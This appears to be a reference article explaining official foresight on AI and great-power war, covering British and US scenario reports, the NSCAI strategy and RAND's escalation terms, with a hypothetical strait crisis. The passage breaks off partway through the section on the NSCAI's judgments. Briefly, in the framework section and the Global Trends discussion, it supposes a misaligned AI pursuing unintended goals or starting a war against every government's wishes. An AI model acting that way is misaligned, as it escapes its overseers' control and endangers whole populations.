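# Government foresight and intelligence scenarios of AI-driven conflict between great powers

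## What official foresight is and how escalation is described

Official foresight is the work governments do to think through possible futures before they have to act in them. Some of it concerns artificial intelligence (AI) and the danger of war between great powers, chiefly the United States and China. Intelligence agencies, science offices, defence ministries and expert commissions do this work and publish part of it for other officials, allies and the public to use.

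A British example is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which contains five stories about 2030. In the last, "Take-Off", AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all mental tasks from 2029. An American partnership of government and companies controls the best systems, China is close behind, and the race between them is as tense as the Cold War. States fear permanent disadvantage and behave recklessly, because "even a small capability lead" could leave a rival "blind and defenceless" through cyberwarfare. Automated systems also make decisions so quickly that each side is more likely to misjudge the other.

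The British scenarios are meant to help civil servants test their plans. The government does not present them as predictions. The document begins with "This is not a statement of policy", and the Office declined to estimate how likely each scenario is. For example, a ministry might plan to rely on the best American AI for its cyber defence. In Take-Off, the US government keeps the leading systems to itself for several months before giving close allies limited access, so the plan would leave Britain exposed during those months. Someone who discovers this in a workshop can still change the plan. The Office left out anything the UK government might do in response so that assumed policies would not affect the test. This omission accounts for some of the scenarios' gloom.

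### Scenario, forecast, estimate and threat assessment

Official documents take several forms, which differ in how much they commit their authors to. The example sentences in this table are fictitious.

| Form | What it is | A sentence about AI and war in that form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario | An internally consistent story of one possible future, written to test plans and not to predict | "In 2031 software picks targets for both fleets, and a collision in fog turns into an exchange of missiles within nine minutes." |
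| Forecast | A statement of what the author expects, with a date, a probability or both | "There is a 3 percent chance that the two navies exchange fire on the advice of AI software before 2031." |
| Intelligence estimate | A formal judgement by intelligence agencies about where things are heading, with a likelihood in words and a statement of confidence | "The rival is likely to put AI targeting software on most of its warships by 2030. We have moderate confidence in this judgement." |
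| Threat assessment | A survey of present and near-term dangers | "The rival's navy is testing AI targeting software that will endanger our ships during the coming year." |

Forecasts are the easiest to check. A single outcome is little evidence of whether a 3 percent forecast was good, but anyone can score a hundred such forecasts against what happened. Scenarios can't be scored this way because they aren't predictions. They can be fairly criticized if they contradict themselves or if planners learned nothing from them.

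Intelligence estimates distinguish the likelihood of an event from confidence in the judgement, which reflects the evidence and reasoning behind it. Readers easily confuse the two. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the US intelligence agencies, used both in *Conflict in the Gray Zone* (2024). It judged that coercion and subversion short of war were likely to become more frequent, diverse and damaging through 2030. It reported moderate confidence in most of its judgements, citing the volume and consistency of the information on what China, Iran, North Korea and Russia want.

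A threat assessment stays closer to the present. The latest *Annual Threat Assessment* (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) uses information up to 14 March and concentrates on the following year. The analysts wrote that AI had already influenced targeting in recent conflicts, a claim that can be checked now because it concerns the past.

In practice, one document can mix these forms, so it helps to check each sentence rather than rely on the document's label. The same threat assessment also forecasts that the number of missiles able to threaten the US homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) lists among its estimates a 2023 paper on North Korea whose title refers to scenarios. The British paper gives no odds for its five scenarios, but its general findings state that AI systems will "likely" operate more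 autonomously by 2030.

Forecasts are easier to check than scenarios, but the Government Office for Science argues, in a description of its *Futures Toolkit* for policymakers, that traditional forecasting relies on past trends and so assumes that the world will stay broadly the same. This criticism is true of forecasters who simply extrapolate a trend, but it applies less to those who estimate the probability that the trend will break.

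### How a team builds scenarios

The basic method has four steps.

1. List the drivers, meaning everything that could push the future one way or another. For AI and war the list might include the supply of advanced chips, the pace of AI research, the ambitions of particular leaders, arms control and the age of the population.
2. Pick the critical uncertainties. These are the drivers that matter a great deal and are also hard to predict. An ageing population affects how many soldiers a country can recruit, but demographers can project it fairly well, so it goes into the background of every story. Whether cyberattack will outrun cyber defence is a better candidate.
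3. Combine the outcomes. Take two uncertainties with two outcomes each: attack beats defence or it does not, and the rivals agree on limits for military AI or they do not. That gives four possible worlds.
4. Write the stories. For each world, the team works out how people got there from the present and what life in it is like for the officials who will use the story.

The Government Office for Science's *Scenarios* worksheet shows that the two-by-two grid in the third step is the simplest version. Each further uncertainty with two outcomes doubles the number of worlds, so five uncertainties give 32, and the team has to throw out the combinations that make no sense.

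The second step involves most of the judgement. If no participant regards war between great powers as a critical uncertainty, the scenarios will not include one. The British team included conflict only as the bad end of "global cooperation", one of its six uncertainties, which also include jobs and the spread of AI through the economy.

### Who publishes, and with what authority

The US National Intelligence Council publishes documents that differ in standing. Between 1997 and 2021 it published seven editions of *Global Trends*, which looks about twenty years ahead. In the 2021 foreword, the council stated that the work gives its own perspective and represents neither the coordinated view of the intelligence agencies nor US policy. In its estimate on the grey zone, by contrast, the council reports judgements and confidence levels as those of the whole intelligence community. A headline that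 begins "US intelligence expects" could therefore fit the estimate but would misdescribe *Global Trends*.

The threat assessment has the strongest legal basis of the American documents because Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2021 calls for it. It contains the agencies' official evaluation of threats and does not set policy.

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) in the defence authorisation act for 2019 as a federal advisory committee. Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 commissioners, whose task was to make recommendations to the President and Congress, without power to bind them. The NSCAI's *Final Report* is therefore a strategy, with draft laws and executive orders, and the commissioners described it as a strategy for winning.

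Britain's Government Office for Science works under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Angela McLean. It wrote its AI scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry, and hopes departments will adopt them as a shared baseline. The scenarios are a planning tool and carry the disclaimer quoted earlier.

Much of the vocabulary for escalation comes from outside government, especially from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation with a long history of military work. RAND's *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025) sets out this vocabulary for two US Army commands. RAND finished the research in July 2023, but security review and sign-off lasted until May 2025, so the pages on AI predate most of the systems now in use, though the general concepts are less dated.

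### One incident in a strait

Imagine two countries, Norland and Sudland. Both have nuclear weapons and both claim the same strait.

The trouble begins in the *grey zone*, the range of hostile acts short of open war. Norland jams the navigation of a Sudland survey ship and pays fishing crews to block the channel. Congress told the US intelligence agencies to agree on their terms, and the National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024) defines armed conflict as protracted confrontation with widespread use of force. Sabotage and even assassination can count as grey-zone acts, so Norland could secretly blow up the survey ship and still be in the grey zone.

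Sudland sends a frigate, which sinks one of the fishing boats. This is *escalation*, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, at any level from pressure short of war to nuclear use. Mazarr and colleagues add that the increase must cross a threshold that at least one side considers significant. Sudland's captain may see the sinking as police work, but it still meets this definition if Norland's government sees it as an act of war. If the frigate then fired missiles at warships, the escalation would be vertical (heavier weapons, new kinds of target). An attack on a Norland base in another ocean would be horizontal escalation.

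The council's lexicon defines escalation more narrowly, as intensifying an operation "to achieve greater effects", which makes it something one side does on purpose. The RAND definition works better for stories like Take-Off, in which a fight can grow without anyone wanting it to. Strategists have often pictured escalation as a ladder, following the Cold War theorist Herman Kahn. Mazarr and colleagues distrust this picture because it makes every step up look like a choice and because the two sides may not see the same rungs.

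That evening the frigate's captain, wanting only to protect the ship, jams a satellite that Norland uses to aim its missiles. But Norland also relies on the satellite to warn it of nuclear attack, and its generals take the sudden loss for the start of one and put their nuclear forces on alert. This is *inadvertent escalation*, which no government intended. Mazarr and colleagues use the term only for cases like this one, where somebody chooses the act but does not foresee the reaction. They class collisions and malfunctions as accidental escalation.

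That distinction is hard to maintain with AI. Suppose Norland's software mistakes a weather balloon for a missile and fires. The error is an accident, but somebody chose not to require a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve the shot. It seems simpler to use "inadvertent escalation" for accidents, misreadings and unforeseen reactions.

Both governments must now decide whether to wait. A crisis has *crisis stability* if neither side gains by striking first. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, studied the nuclear version for the United States and the Soviet Union by comparing how badly each side would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited and risked the enemy's strike. As a toy example, suppose Norland expects to lose 40 if it strikes first, because Sudland will hit back with whatever weapons survive. It expects to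 lose 100 if Sudland strikes first, and nothing if both hold off. If *p* is the chance that Sudland strikes while Norland waits, Norland's expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so it does better to wait as long as *p* is below 0.4.

If Norland acquires software that finds most of Sudland's hidden launchers, it loses only 10 by striking first, and the break-even point drops to 0.1. Sudland's generals can do the same calculation. They see that Norland has more reason to strike, so they become readier to strike first themselves, and *p* rises. This is why Kent and colleagues define stability in terms of perception, as existing when neither superpower sees the other as motivated to strike first.

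Norland has a *decisive advantage* if its lead is large enough to disarm or dominate Sudland before Sudland can respond. In the strait, this might come from an AI system that shuts down Sudland's radars, radios and launch controls within a minute. Norland would then lose nothing by striking first, whatever it believed about Sudland's plans. Sudland may foresee this months ahead, which would give it a motive for *preventive war*, a war that a country starts now because it expects to be weaker later. The technology would have to be very capable to give Norland this advantage, because a country with nuclear submarines at sea can still shoot back after losing its radars.

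### Four questions for every document

In the strait scenario, the crisis starts with a territorial dispute that has nothing to do with AI. In Take-Off, the Office describes the tension and the race behind it, but no incident that starts a war.

Mazarr and colleagues identified 15 factors that drive escalation after reviewing earlier theory, six historical cases from Suez to the US destruction of a satellite in 2008, new technologies, and Chinese and Russian thinking. The factors include threats to a rival's command systems and anything that looks like preparation for a disarming strike. The frigate's jamming would fit both. The researchers insist that nobody can reduce the risk to a single number.

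Less has been written about what stops escalation. Mazarr and colleagues admit that their chapter on theory gives little attention to de-escalation, and they warn that a limit is hard to restore once it is broken. In the strait scenario, a phone call about the satellite might be enough to stop the escalation if it came before the alert.

In these scenarios, AI can be a weapon, an adviser, the prize that rivals race for, or an actor in its own right if it is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or operators did not intend. In Take-Off it plays all four roles at once, which makes it difficult to tell which role would cause the damage.

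## The US National Intelligence Council's Global Trends reports

The National Intelligence Council expects countries to keep fighting for the same reasons as before, but in new ways. It states this most clearly in *The Future of the Battlefield*, a companion paper to the 2021 edition of *Global Trends*. The reasons include the protection of resources, economic disparities, ideological differences, and the pursuit of power and influence. The new ways of fighting combine AI and better sensors with weapons such as hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight.

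The council doesn't argue for this position at length, but its publications contain material for a good case. AI rarely gives two countries something new to quarrel about. Norland and Sudland, the imaginary rivals, would both want the strait even if neither had computers. A new weapon also doesn't determine how countries will use it. The council gives the example of 1919, when aircraft carriers, tanks and submarines already existed. It was easy to guess that they would appear in the next great war, but hard to foresee how each country would use them, given its own experience and traditions.

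A chart in the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) lists long-standing restraints that could keep major powers from full-scale war: the cost, the fear of losing control once fighting starts, nuclear forces that would survive a first strike, and cheaper ways to hurt a rival, such as cyberattacks. Better software on one side doesn't obviously remove any of these. The chart also lists factors that make such a war more likely. Many are political, including growing nationalism, weaker arms control and more rule by individual strongmen. The list also includes "AI decisionmaking", near its entry for long-range weapons.

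The position's weak point is its very broad list of old reasons for war. If China attacked the United States to stop it from building an AI system that could dominate the world, the council could classify that war as a pursuit of power and influence. So the position might be right but of little help in estimating how much more likely AI makes war. A war can also have an old motive and a new trigger. Since the council's chart includes AI decision-making, its position makes most sense as a claim about motives.

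A clear exception would be a war that a misaligned AI started against the wishes of every government. The council wrote very little about this possibility. The 2021 edition of Global Trends includes runaway AI in a short list of low-probability threats to life on a global scale, alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. Vu (2021), formerly of the US Office of Naval Research, repeated most of that list in a commentary and argued that planning for such dangers could make societies more resilient.

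### From three questions to five scenarios

*Global Trends 2040* is the latest edition available, because the council did not publish the one due in 2025. It has three parts, each more uncertain than the last. The first covers population, the environment, economics and technology, where the council thought it could make projections with reasonable confidence. The second covers how societies, states and the international system might respond, which is harder to foresee because it depends on human choices. The third presents the scenarios. The National Intelligence Council's *GT 2040 Acknowledgements* list contractors who ran simulations and scenario exercises, and more than a dozen organisations that contributed research, including RAND.

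The critical uncertainties are three questions, which the council set out in *Charting the Future Amid Uncertainty*, the introduction to the scenarios.

- How severe are the global challenges ahead, such as climate change, disease and financial crises?
- How do states and other actors engage with the world?
- What do states prioritise?

The answer to the first question divides the scenarios into two groups. In three of them, the challenges get worse gradually, and the rivalry between the United States and China shapes most events. In the other two, severe shocks force both countries to deal with a problem larger than their rivalry. The remaining questions help separate the scenarios within each group. In one of the two shock scenarios, for instance, states choose self-sufficiency, while in the other many of them join a coalition with campaign groups and charities.

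This is looser than the two-by-two grid. The second and third questions are too open to have only two answers each, and the council wrote five scenarios that it considered plausible and distinct. None of the questions is about AI or war, and none of the scenarios includes a war between great powers.

| Scenario | The United States and China | Force | AI in the story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renaissance of Democracies | The United States and its allies pull ahead while China stagnates | China makes threatening moves in the South China Sea, short of direct violence | Appears twice, as a research priority and as a field that the allies lead |
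| A World Adrift | China becomes the leading power in Asia | China coerces Taiwan into talks on unification by 2035 | Absent |
| Competitive Coexistence | They restore trade and compete for influence | Cyberattacks and espionage, with a low risk of major war | Absent |
| Separate Silos | Each is at the centre of its own bloc | Small wars between blocs, while the larger militaries avoid direct conflict | Appears once, as a help to the blocs' economies |
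| Tragedy and Mobilization | China leads a famine response with the European Union, and the United States joins slowly | Riots, terrorism and cyberattacks, but no war between major powers | Absent |

The National Intelligence Council's *Scenario 2*, A World Adrift, comes closest to depicting a confrontation. A slow vaccine rollout, debt and political deadlock weaken the rich democracies, and China passes the United States as the largest economy by 2030. Japan and South Korea doubt American protection enough to start their own nuclear weapons programmes. By 2035, Chinese economic and military pressure pushes Taiwan's government into talks. The council doesn't explain what the military pressure consisted of or how Washington responded, so readers can't tell how close the United States and China came to fighting. Afterwards, China's neighbours worry that its army will turn to other regional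 disputes. Because the coercion succeeds, the scenario offers little to a planner who wants to know how coercion escalates.

The National Intelligence Council's *Scenario 1*, Renaissance of Democracies, is more useful for thinking about AI, even though AI is in the background. By the mid-2030s, the United States and its allies are the established leaders in AI, robotics, biotechnology and several other fields, while repression and an ageing population have held China back. China and Russia respond by investing in disinformation technology and in weapons that offset American advantages. They become less predictable and more aggressive towards their neighbours, but they don't attack the United States. In the British government's Take-Off scenario, by contrast, states become reckless because they fear that a rival might gain even a small lead. This difference is partly due to how much AI can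 do in each scenario. In the American one, AI is one useful technology among several, so China loses influence and growth by falling behind but does not face the threat of sudden defeat.

In the National Intelligence Council's *Scenario 3*, Competitive Coexistence, trade keeps the peace. After the trade restrictions of the 2020s, each side concludes that it needs the other to prosper. They still compete in the South China Sea, but they intervene to stop small conflicts from growing into something that would threaten the world economy. In *Scenario 4*, Separate Silos, trade breaks down, but the larger militaries still avoid war with each other because governments are preoccupied with internal security. The blocs fight smaller wars over scarce resources, with the Arctic and space as possible flashpoints, and more countries acquire nuclear weapons. Somewhat surprisingly, major powers avoid war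 in both scenarios, whether they trade heavily or hardly at all. Both outcomes are possible, but the two scenarios don't show whether trade makes much difference.

The National Intelligence Council's fifth scenario, *Tragedy and Mobilization*, describes a global famine and has almost nothing to do with military rivalry. Failing fisheries and harvests cause the famine in the early 2030s. Rumours about bread shortages set off violence in Philadelphia that kills thousands of people in three days. China joins the European Union's relief effort partly to calm unrest in its own cities.

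AI appears three times in the five scenarios, never as a weapon or as an adviser to commanders. Yet in the second part of the same report, the council expects the risk of conflict between major powers to rise. Nearly everything the council thinks about AI and war is in the chapters before the scenarios and in the companion paper.

### Four ways to use the new weapons

The National Intelligence Council explains in a scope note to *The Future of the Battlefield* that the paper concentrates on how people will fight and does not examine the causes of future wars in detail. That is reasonable for a paper about weapons, but it means the opening claim about old causes is an assumption and doesn't show that AI won't cause wars.

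The council divides its subject into hardware (weapons), software (doctrine and training) and users. AI matters most in two areas of hardware. The first is connectivity, the ability to find the enemy, share information and direct forces. By 2040, cheap sensors and automated analysis may shift the advantage from forces trying to hide to those trying to find them. The second is autonomy. Some governments may not insist on a human in the loop, so weapons that choose and attack their own targets could be on the battlefield by 2040. The council also notes that AI can help commanders make decisions or make the decisions itself.

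In 2021, the council had doubts about how well AI would work in combat. It judged that AI did well at narrow tasks but made mistakes when its input was confusing, as it usually is in combat. It thought autonomous weapons could shut down, wander off or fire on their own side. The judgement about narrow tasks is now out of date, but software is still hard to test on a battlefield where the enemy feeds it false data.

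According to the paper, cheaper and more numerous sensors, together with commercial computing power, could make submarines easier to detect. Submarines are among the main reasons a nuclear power can expect to retaliate after a surprise attack. The council's chart on major-power war counts this ability as a restraint, provided there is no major technological change. A reliable way to track submarines would be such a change, and the council thought it might arrive by 2040. One of the strongest reasons for expecting the old restraints to hold therefore depends on that technology not arriving.

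On doctrine, the council offers four visions of how armed forces might use all this, which a country could combine.

- Fast offense opens a war with hypersonic and other advanced missiles, which hit military and civilian infrastructure almost simultaneously, before the defender can respond. The missiles have such long range that the attacker hardly needs to move forces beforehand, so the victim gets less warning.
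- Zone defense suits small states that want to protect their own territory. Drones that fly far from home need large and expensive airframes, but a country that only wants to watch and defend its own coast can use many small, cheap ones.
- Distributed warfare spreads forces out so that accurate missiles have no concentrated target. The scattered units depend on communications, and if the enemy cuts these, the network breaks into pieces that can't fight effectively.
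- Hybrid and non-kinetic warfare stays mostly in the grey zone, with deniable proxies, private military companies, attacks on undersea cables, cyber operations and the jamming of satellite navigation.

The council doesn't mention AI by name in any of the four, though unmanned systems are central to zone defense and most of the others depend on good sensors. The four would also affect a crisis differently. Fast offense rewards whoever shoots first. Zone defense should make a crisis calmer, since short-range drones are much better at sinking an invasion fleet than at supporting an invasion. Distributed warfare could also help, because scattered forces are harder to destroy in one blow, but it gives the enemy a strong reason to attack communications at the outset.

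### How the council expects fighting to spread

In the companion paper, the council describes two main ways these weapons could lead to an unplanned war. The first is pressure to strike early. If hypersonic and other precision missiles are as hard to stop as most people assume, they would be ideal for a first strike, but also valuable targets. In a crisis, leaders might fire them for fear of losing them on the ground.

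In the strait example, Norland did better to wait as long as the chance of a Sudland attack was below 0.4. Suppose Sudland buys hypersonic missiles that can destroy most of Norland's missiles in a few minutes. If Norland's expected loss from being hit first rises from 100 to 160, while its expected loss from striking first stays at 40, the break-even probability falls to 40 divided by 160, or 0.25. Norland is no more able to win, but it is readier to strike first because waiting has become more dangerous.

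The pressure in this argument comes mainly from the missiles' speed and accuracy. AI has a supporting role in finding mobile launchers, against which a fast missile is otherwise of little use. The argument is also conditional. The council notes that lasers and high-power microwaves might one day defend against hypersonic missiles, although neither had been proven in combat and fog or reflective surfaces can weaken a laser.

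The second way begins in the grey zone, where a government uses proxies or cyberattacks and bets that the other side won't escalate. Neither side can be sure how the other will react. The council's examples are the deaths of state-backed private contractors and cyberattacks that disable critical infrastructure or disrupt an election. Private military companies make escalation harder to control. The council thought that those working for a great power might get access to its best technology and might find new uses for it before the state's military does, because they lack the military's bureaucracy. A rival attacked by such a company has to guess whether the government behind it approved the operation.

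The council expects a future war to be deadlier than past wars but not necessarily more decisive. It thinks future weapons could, in the opening minutes of a war, do damage comparable to the 1941 Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which killed more than 2,400 Americans and crippled the US battleship fleet in the Pacific.

The second half depends partly on how people react to a disaster. A country that suffers such a blow might give up, from shock or because it has too little left to fight with. Or it might fight on regardless of cost, as the United States did after 1941. The council also gives a material reason in the international chapter of *Global Trends 2040*. In a long war between major powers, both sides lose or use up their most advanced weapons and can't replace them quickly, so the technology that mattered in the first week may matter less later.

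Pearl Harbor is an imperfect comparison because Japan could not reach the American shipyards and aircraft factories that let the United States rebuild. In the same paper, the council expects long-range missiles and cyberattacks to threaten places that distance used to protect. A country that lost its fleet, power grid and communications on the same morning would have less to rebuild with, however much its people wanted to keep fighting. The council's phrase "not necessarily" leaves room for a quick victory, and the council grants that leaders who expected one have sometimes been right.

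Whether leaders start a war depends more on what they believe than on whether they are right. The council points out that governments have for centuries started wars because they thought they had an edge that would bring quick victory. A government that overrates its AI system could be as willing to start a war as one whose system is decisive, and could end up fighting a long war.

### Deterrence and the advantage of moving first

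*International*, the chapter on relations between states in the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*, contains the report's fullest account of why deterrence may get harder. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to do something by threatening harm in return. The council thinks this has always been difficult outside nuclear strategy, and that new kinds of attack make it harder. Many countries have no clear doctrine for their new weapons, so rivals don't share an understanding of what would provoke a response. If Norland sinks an unmanned Sudland boat, for instance, Sudland might treat it as vandalism, because nobody died, or as an attack on its navy. Norland has little past practice to help it predict which.

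The council expects fighting between states to escalate faster and with less warning. Leaders will have less time to respond, which will put more pressure on them to delegate decisions to subordinates or automate some of them. Sensors will also produce more data than staff officers can digest, so many militaries will need AI just to understand what is happening and prepare options for their political leaders. A government could therefore come to depend on AI in a crisis without deciding to let a machine fire a weapon. The council thinks the extra speed is likely to raise the risk of miscalculation and inadvertent escalation to full-scale war.

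The report doesn't spell out how automation could reinforce itself. If one side automates to save time, the other has less time and more reason to automate as well. A government that wanted to slow down would need some confidence that its rival was doing the same.

In the same chapter, the council also expects a "first mover advantage" in AI, biotechnology and data-driven decision-making. Those who develop and adopt the technology early will be better able to influence populations, know more than their competitors and prepare for shocks. This is different from an advantage in striking first, though the phrase is easy to misread that way.

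The National Intelligence Council's chapters differ slightly on how large a country's lead could become. In *Technology*, the council predicts strong advantages for countries that build AI into their armed forces, and it considers new technological "hegemonies" possible in the 2030s. In the international chapter, it doubts that any single state will be able to dominate across all regions and domains. These judgements are compatible, since a country could lead the world in AI without being able to disarm a nuclear rival. The council also expects countries to develop ways to confuse or defeat an enemy's AI, which would reduce the value of a lead. It mentions artificial general intelligence, which it describes as a future system that may match or exceed a person's ability to understand and learn, but does not examine how one country's sole possession of such a system would affect the balance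 of power.

The council provides the premises for an argument that an AI lead could start a war, but it doesn't make that argument. It warns that leaders in a crisis might feel they need to strike first to save their advanced weapons from a surprise attack, but it does not discuss a country attacking because it is losing the AI race.

The technology chapter links AI to escalation more directly, warning that widespread adoption of AI in warfare increases the risk of "unintended engagement or escalation". Limits on military AI might help, but the council expects them to be hard to agree on because governments define AI differently, the same systems have civilian uses, and companies that often work across borders build much of the technology. It thinks a frightening enough crisis could persuade governments to agree on limits.

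### "Orbits", a crisis told from start to finish

The council had written a story about such a crisis four years earlier, in the 2017 edition of *Global Trends*. "Orbits", one of that edition's three scenarios, is about major powers that each try to control their own region. The council wrote it as the memoir of a US national security adviser who looks back in 2032 on the presidency of a fictional President Smith.

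1. In the early 2020s, political polarisation and tight budgets make the United States less active abroad. China and Russia see a chance to gain influence over their neighbours, and Iran tries the same in the Middle East.
2. By the mid-2020s, the major powers are contesting spheres of influence. China, Iran and Russia rely on economic coercion, propaganda, cyber intrusions and proxies. American experts generally agree that nobody's interests would be served by direct military conflict.
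3. President Smith strengthens alliances and sends US forces more often to assert freedom of navigation. China, Iran and Russia deploy more long-range precision weapons. Their leaders are insecure at home and believe that they can't afford to look weak, which Washington does not fully realise.
4. Several incidents come close to starting a wider conflict. A Chinese autonomous underwater vehicle and a Japanese Coast Guard ship collide off the Senkaku islands. Cyberattacks, which investigators link to Russian hackers, hit European financial centres. Iran threatens to fire ballistic missiles at Saudi energy and desalination plants.
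5. India and Pakistan abandon a treaty on sharing river water. Explosions follow in New Delhi, and India quickly blames extremists based in Pakistan. Pakistan denies involvement, and both countries mobilise.
6. For a few days, cyberattacks make it hard for either side to understand what is happening. AI systems that support military decision-makers mistake signals meant to deter for signs of aggression.
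7. In 2028, a nuclear weapon explodes in a South Asian desert, the first use in a conflict since 1945.
8. The United States and China defuse the crisis, which comes close to a full nuclear exchange.

Autonomous systems and AI play a part twice, first in the collision off the Senkakus. The council gives no cause, so we can't tell whether the vehicle's software failed, its operators sent it too close, or the Japanese ship was at fault. This is the only incident in the story that directly involves an autonomous machine and a major power's rival, and it stops short of war.

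The second time, AI advises the officers, who still make the decisions, so a rule requiring a human in the loop might not have helped. Someone who must approve every launch can still approve the wrong one if the screen wrongly shows that the enemy is about to attack.

The council gives no detail about the misreading, but it could happen if Pakistan moved its missiles out of their bases so that India couldn't destroy them there, intending this as a warning that it could still hit back. Software trained to recognize preparations for an attack might flag the movement as the start of one, since a country about to fire would also move its missiles. The cyberattacks make matters worse by leaving officers with less independent information to check the software against.

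Without the AI, the scenario would still be a serious crisis between two nuclear powers, with a water dispute, explosions, mobilisation and cyberattacks. Elsewhere in the 2017 edition, the council describes a danger in the region that doesn't involve AI. India and Pakistan had kept their warheads apart from their missiles, which gave leaders some time before they could use them. Weapons on ships or submarines have to be ready to fire, so deploying them there removes that delay and increases the risk of inadvertent escalation.

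Orbits therefore fits the council's position about old motives well, but that position offers little comfort, because in the story AI helps turn a crisis into nuclear use. The story is thin evidence. It mentions the AI adviser in only one sentence, attributed to a fictional investigation, and a story like this can show that a chain of events makes sense but not that it is likely. The council itself describes good scenarios as far more art than science.

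Gregory Treverton, who chaired the council until January 2017, came closer to a forecast a few months later in *If Today's Geopolitical Trends Continue* (Treverton, 2017). He repeated that the scenarios were not predictions but wrote that the world seemed to be on the track Orbits described. He presumably meant the rise of nationalism and insecurity, not a nuclear explosion on a particular date. He drew the political lesson from the explosion that rivalries not involving Russia can also be dangerous, and that ambition and insecurity at home drive them too.

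The great powers in Orbits never fight each other, and they eventually act as peacemakers. The narrator admits that they were lucky and doesn't explain what the Americans and Chinese did to stop the war. Afterwards the United States, China and Russia agree to limit the weapons most likely to cause escalation, and President Smith and the Chinese president share the Nobel Peace Prize. In its notes on the scenario, the council warns that a near miss might not lead to such cooperation.

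## The US National Security Commission on AI and its case for winning the competition

The National Intelligence Council describes possible futures and leaves policy to others, whereas Congress asked the NSCAI for policy recommendations. *The Final Report*, delivered on 1 March 2021, quotes the commission's mandate to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021), written for the Arms Control Association, points out that the founding law also told the commissioners to consider how the United States could "maintain a technological advantage". Their assignment was therefore to explain how the country could stay ahead, and Congress did not ask them whether competing was a good idea.

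Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Safra Catz (Oracle), Andrew Jassy (Amazon), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) and Andrew Moore (Google) worked for companies that sell computing services to the government. The other nine members were Steve Chien, Mignon Clyburn, Chris Darby, Kenneth Ford, José-Marie Griffiths, Gilman Louie, William Mark, Jason Matheny and Katharina McFarland. The group knew the technology well, though some members' employers stood to gain from the spending it recommended.

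### Why second place was not enough

NSCAI argued first that a machine that can perceive, evaluate and act faster and more accurately than a person has an advantage in any field, and it was sure that rivals would use this advantage in war. Unaided human operators could not keep up with drone swarms, missile attacks or automated cyberattacks, so NSCAI called facing such an enemy without AI "an invitation to disaster". It thought China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade.

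The commission thought a ban on AI weapons would not help because Russia and China would probably ignore it while the United States and its allies obeyed. It concluded that the United States had to win the AI competition. It wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025, non-defence AI research funding to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and American chips to stay at least two generations ahead of China's. It accepted that AI weapons could start a war nobody wanted, and wanted the United States to lead the effort to reduce that risk.

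The commissioners argued that the United States must win the competition because rivals will use AI, and because advances in AI build on themselves and give large advantages to whoever moves first. The argument needs the second premise because a country might need automated air defences to survive an automated attack without having to lead in everything. If the premise is true, a country in second place may keep falling further behind. The same argument applies equally to China, which would have as much reason to seek the lead.

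In September 2020, before the commission finished, three organisations that work on the risks of AI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, submitted *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). They agreed that the United States should invest in AI and try to keep its edge, but warned that pursuing the edge single-mindedly could make the country less safe.

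Part of their case was the security dilemma, in which one side arms to protect itself, the other sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less secure. They thought AI made this worse because a rival's software is harder to assess than its tanks or missiles. AI could also make governments doubt that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. The three groups also cited a RAND war game in warning that automated systems might trigger each other and start a "flash war".

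In the fourth chapter of the NSCAI report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners agree that "unchecked global use" of these weapons could lead to unintended escalation and crisis instability, but they see the danger mainly in other countries' weapons, which they expect to be less well tested. They also write that competition could push states to field untested systems and to favour designs that react too fast for human oversight. The United States would face the same pressure, especially with a target date of 2025, and the commissioners relied on the Pentagon's review procedures to resist it.

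The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* questions the premise that AI will decide future battles. The commissioners expected "algorithm against algorithm" to matter more than the size of armies. If they overestimated AI's importance, the United States could accept the risks of a race for a fairly small military gain.

### One future and a choice

The commission described the threats and made recommendations. Its report has sixteen chapters in two parts, one on defending the country and one on winning the technology competition, and separate "blueprints" spell out the steps for the government. The commissioners described one future, in which AI spreads through war and business, and offered a choice between shaping it and being "swept along by it". The council and the British government instead combined critical uncertainties into several scenarios.

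This makes the strategy hard to test, because a planner can't check how it would perform if China's economy stalled or Beijing proposed serious limits on military AI. The three groups had urged the government to plan for surprises such as an easing of tensions with China or Russia, and reminded the commission that most analysts had failed to foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union. They asked for more scenarios, which they considered useful but easy to trust too much, but they mainly wanted institutions that could adjust when expectations proved wrong. They also complained that the 2017 edition of *Global Trends* had treated AI more as a threat to jobs than to security.

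The format also affects how the commission explains war. "Orbits", the council's story from the same 2017 edition, follows a crisis from its political origins to a nuclear explosion. NSCAI instead lists causes of unintended escalation. A system may fail to work as intended, the two sides' systems may interact in untested ways, or a machine or person may misread a signal. Faster fighting then leaves less time to de-escalate.

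The second cause is the least familiar. Suppose Norland programs its patrol boats to follow any unknown vessel, and Sudland programs its own to turn and confront anything that follows them. Both programs work as intended, and each navy tested its own boats without trouble. The first time the boats meet in the strait, they may ram each other.

A list like this is more useful to engineers than to diplomats. Each cause suggests something to test or redesign, but the list doesn't say what the countries were quarrelling about or when somebody could have stopped the fight. It also leaves out wars that a government starts deliberately. The commissioners mention that rivals might fear a surprise American attack using AI, but the chapter doesn't examine how they might act on that fear.

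### The four judgments

The commissioners reached four judgments about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack their own targets.

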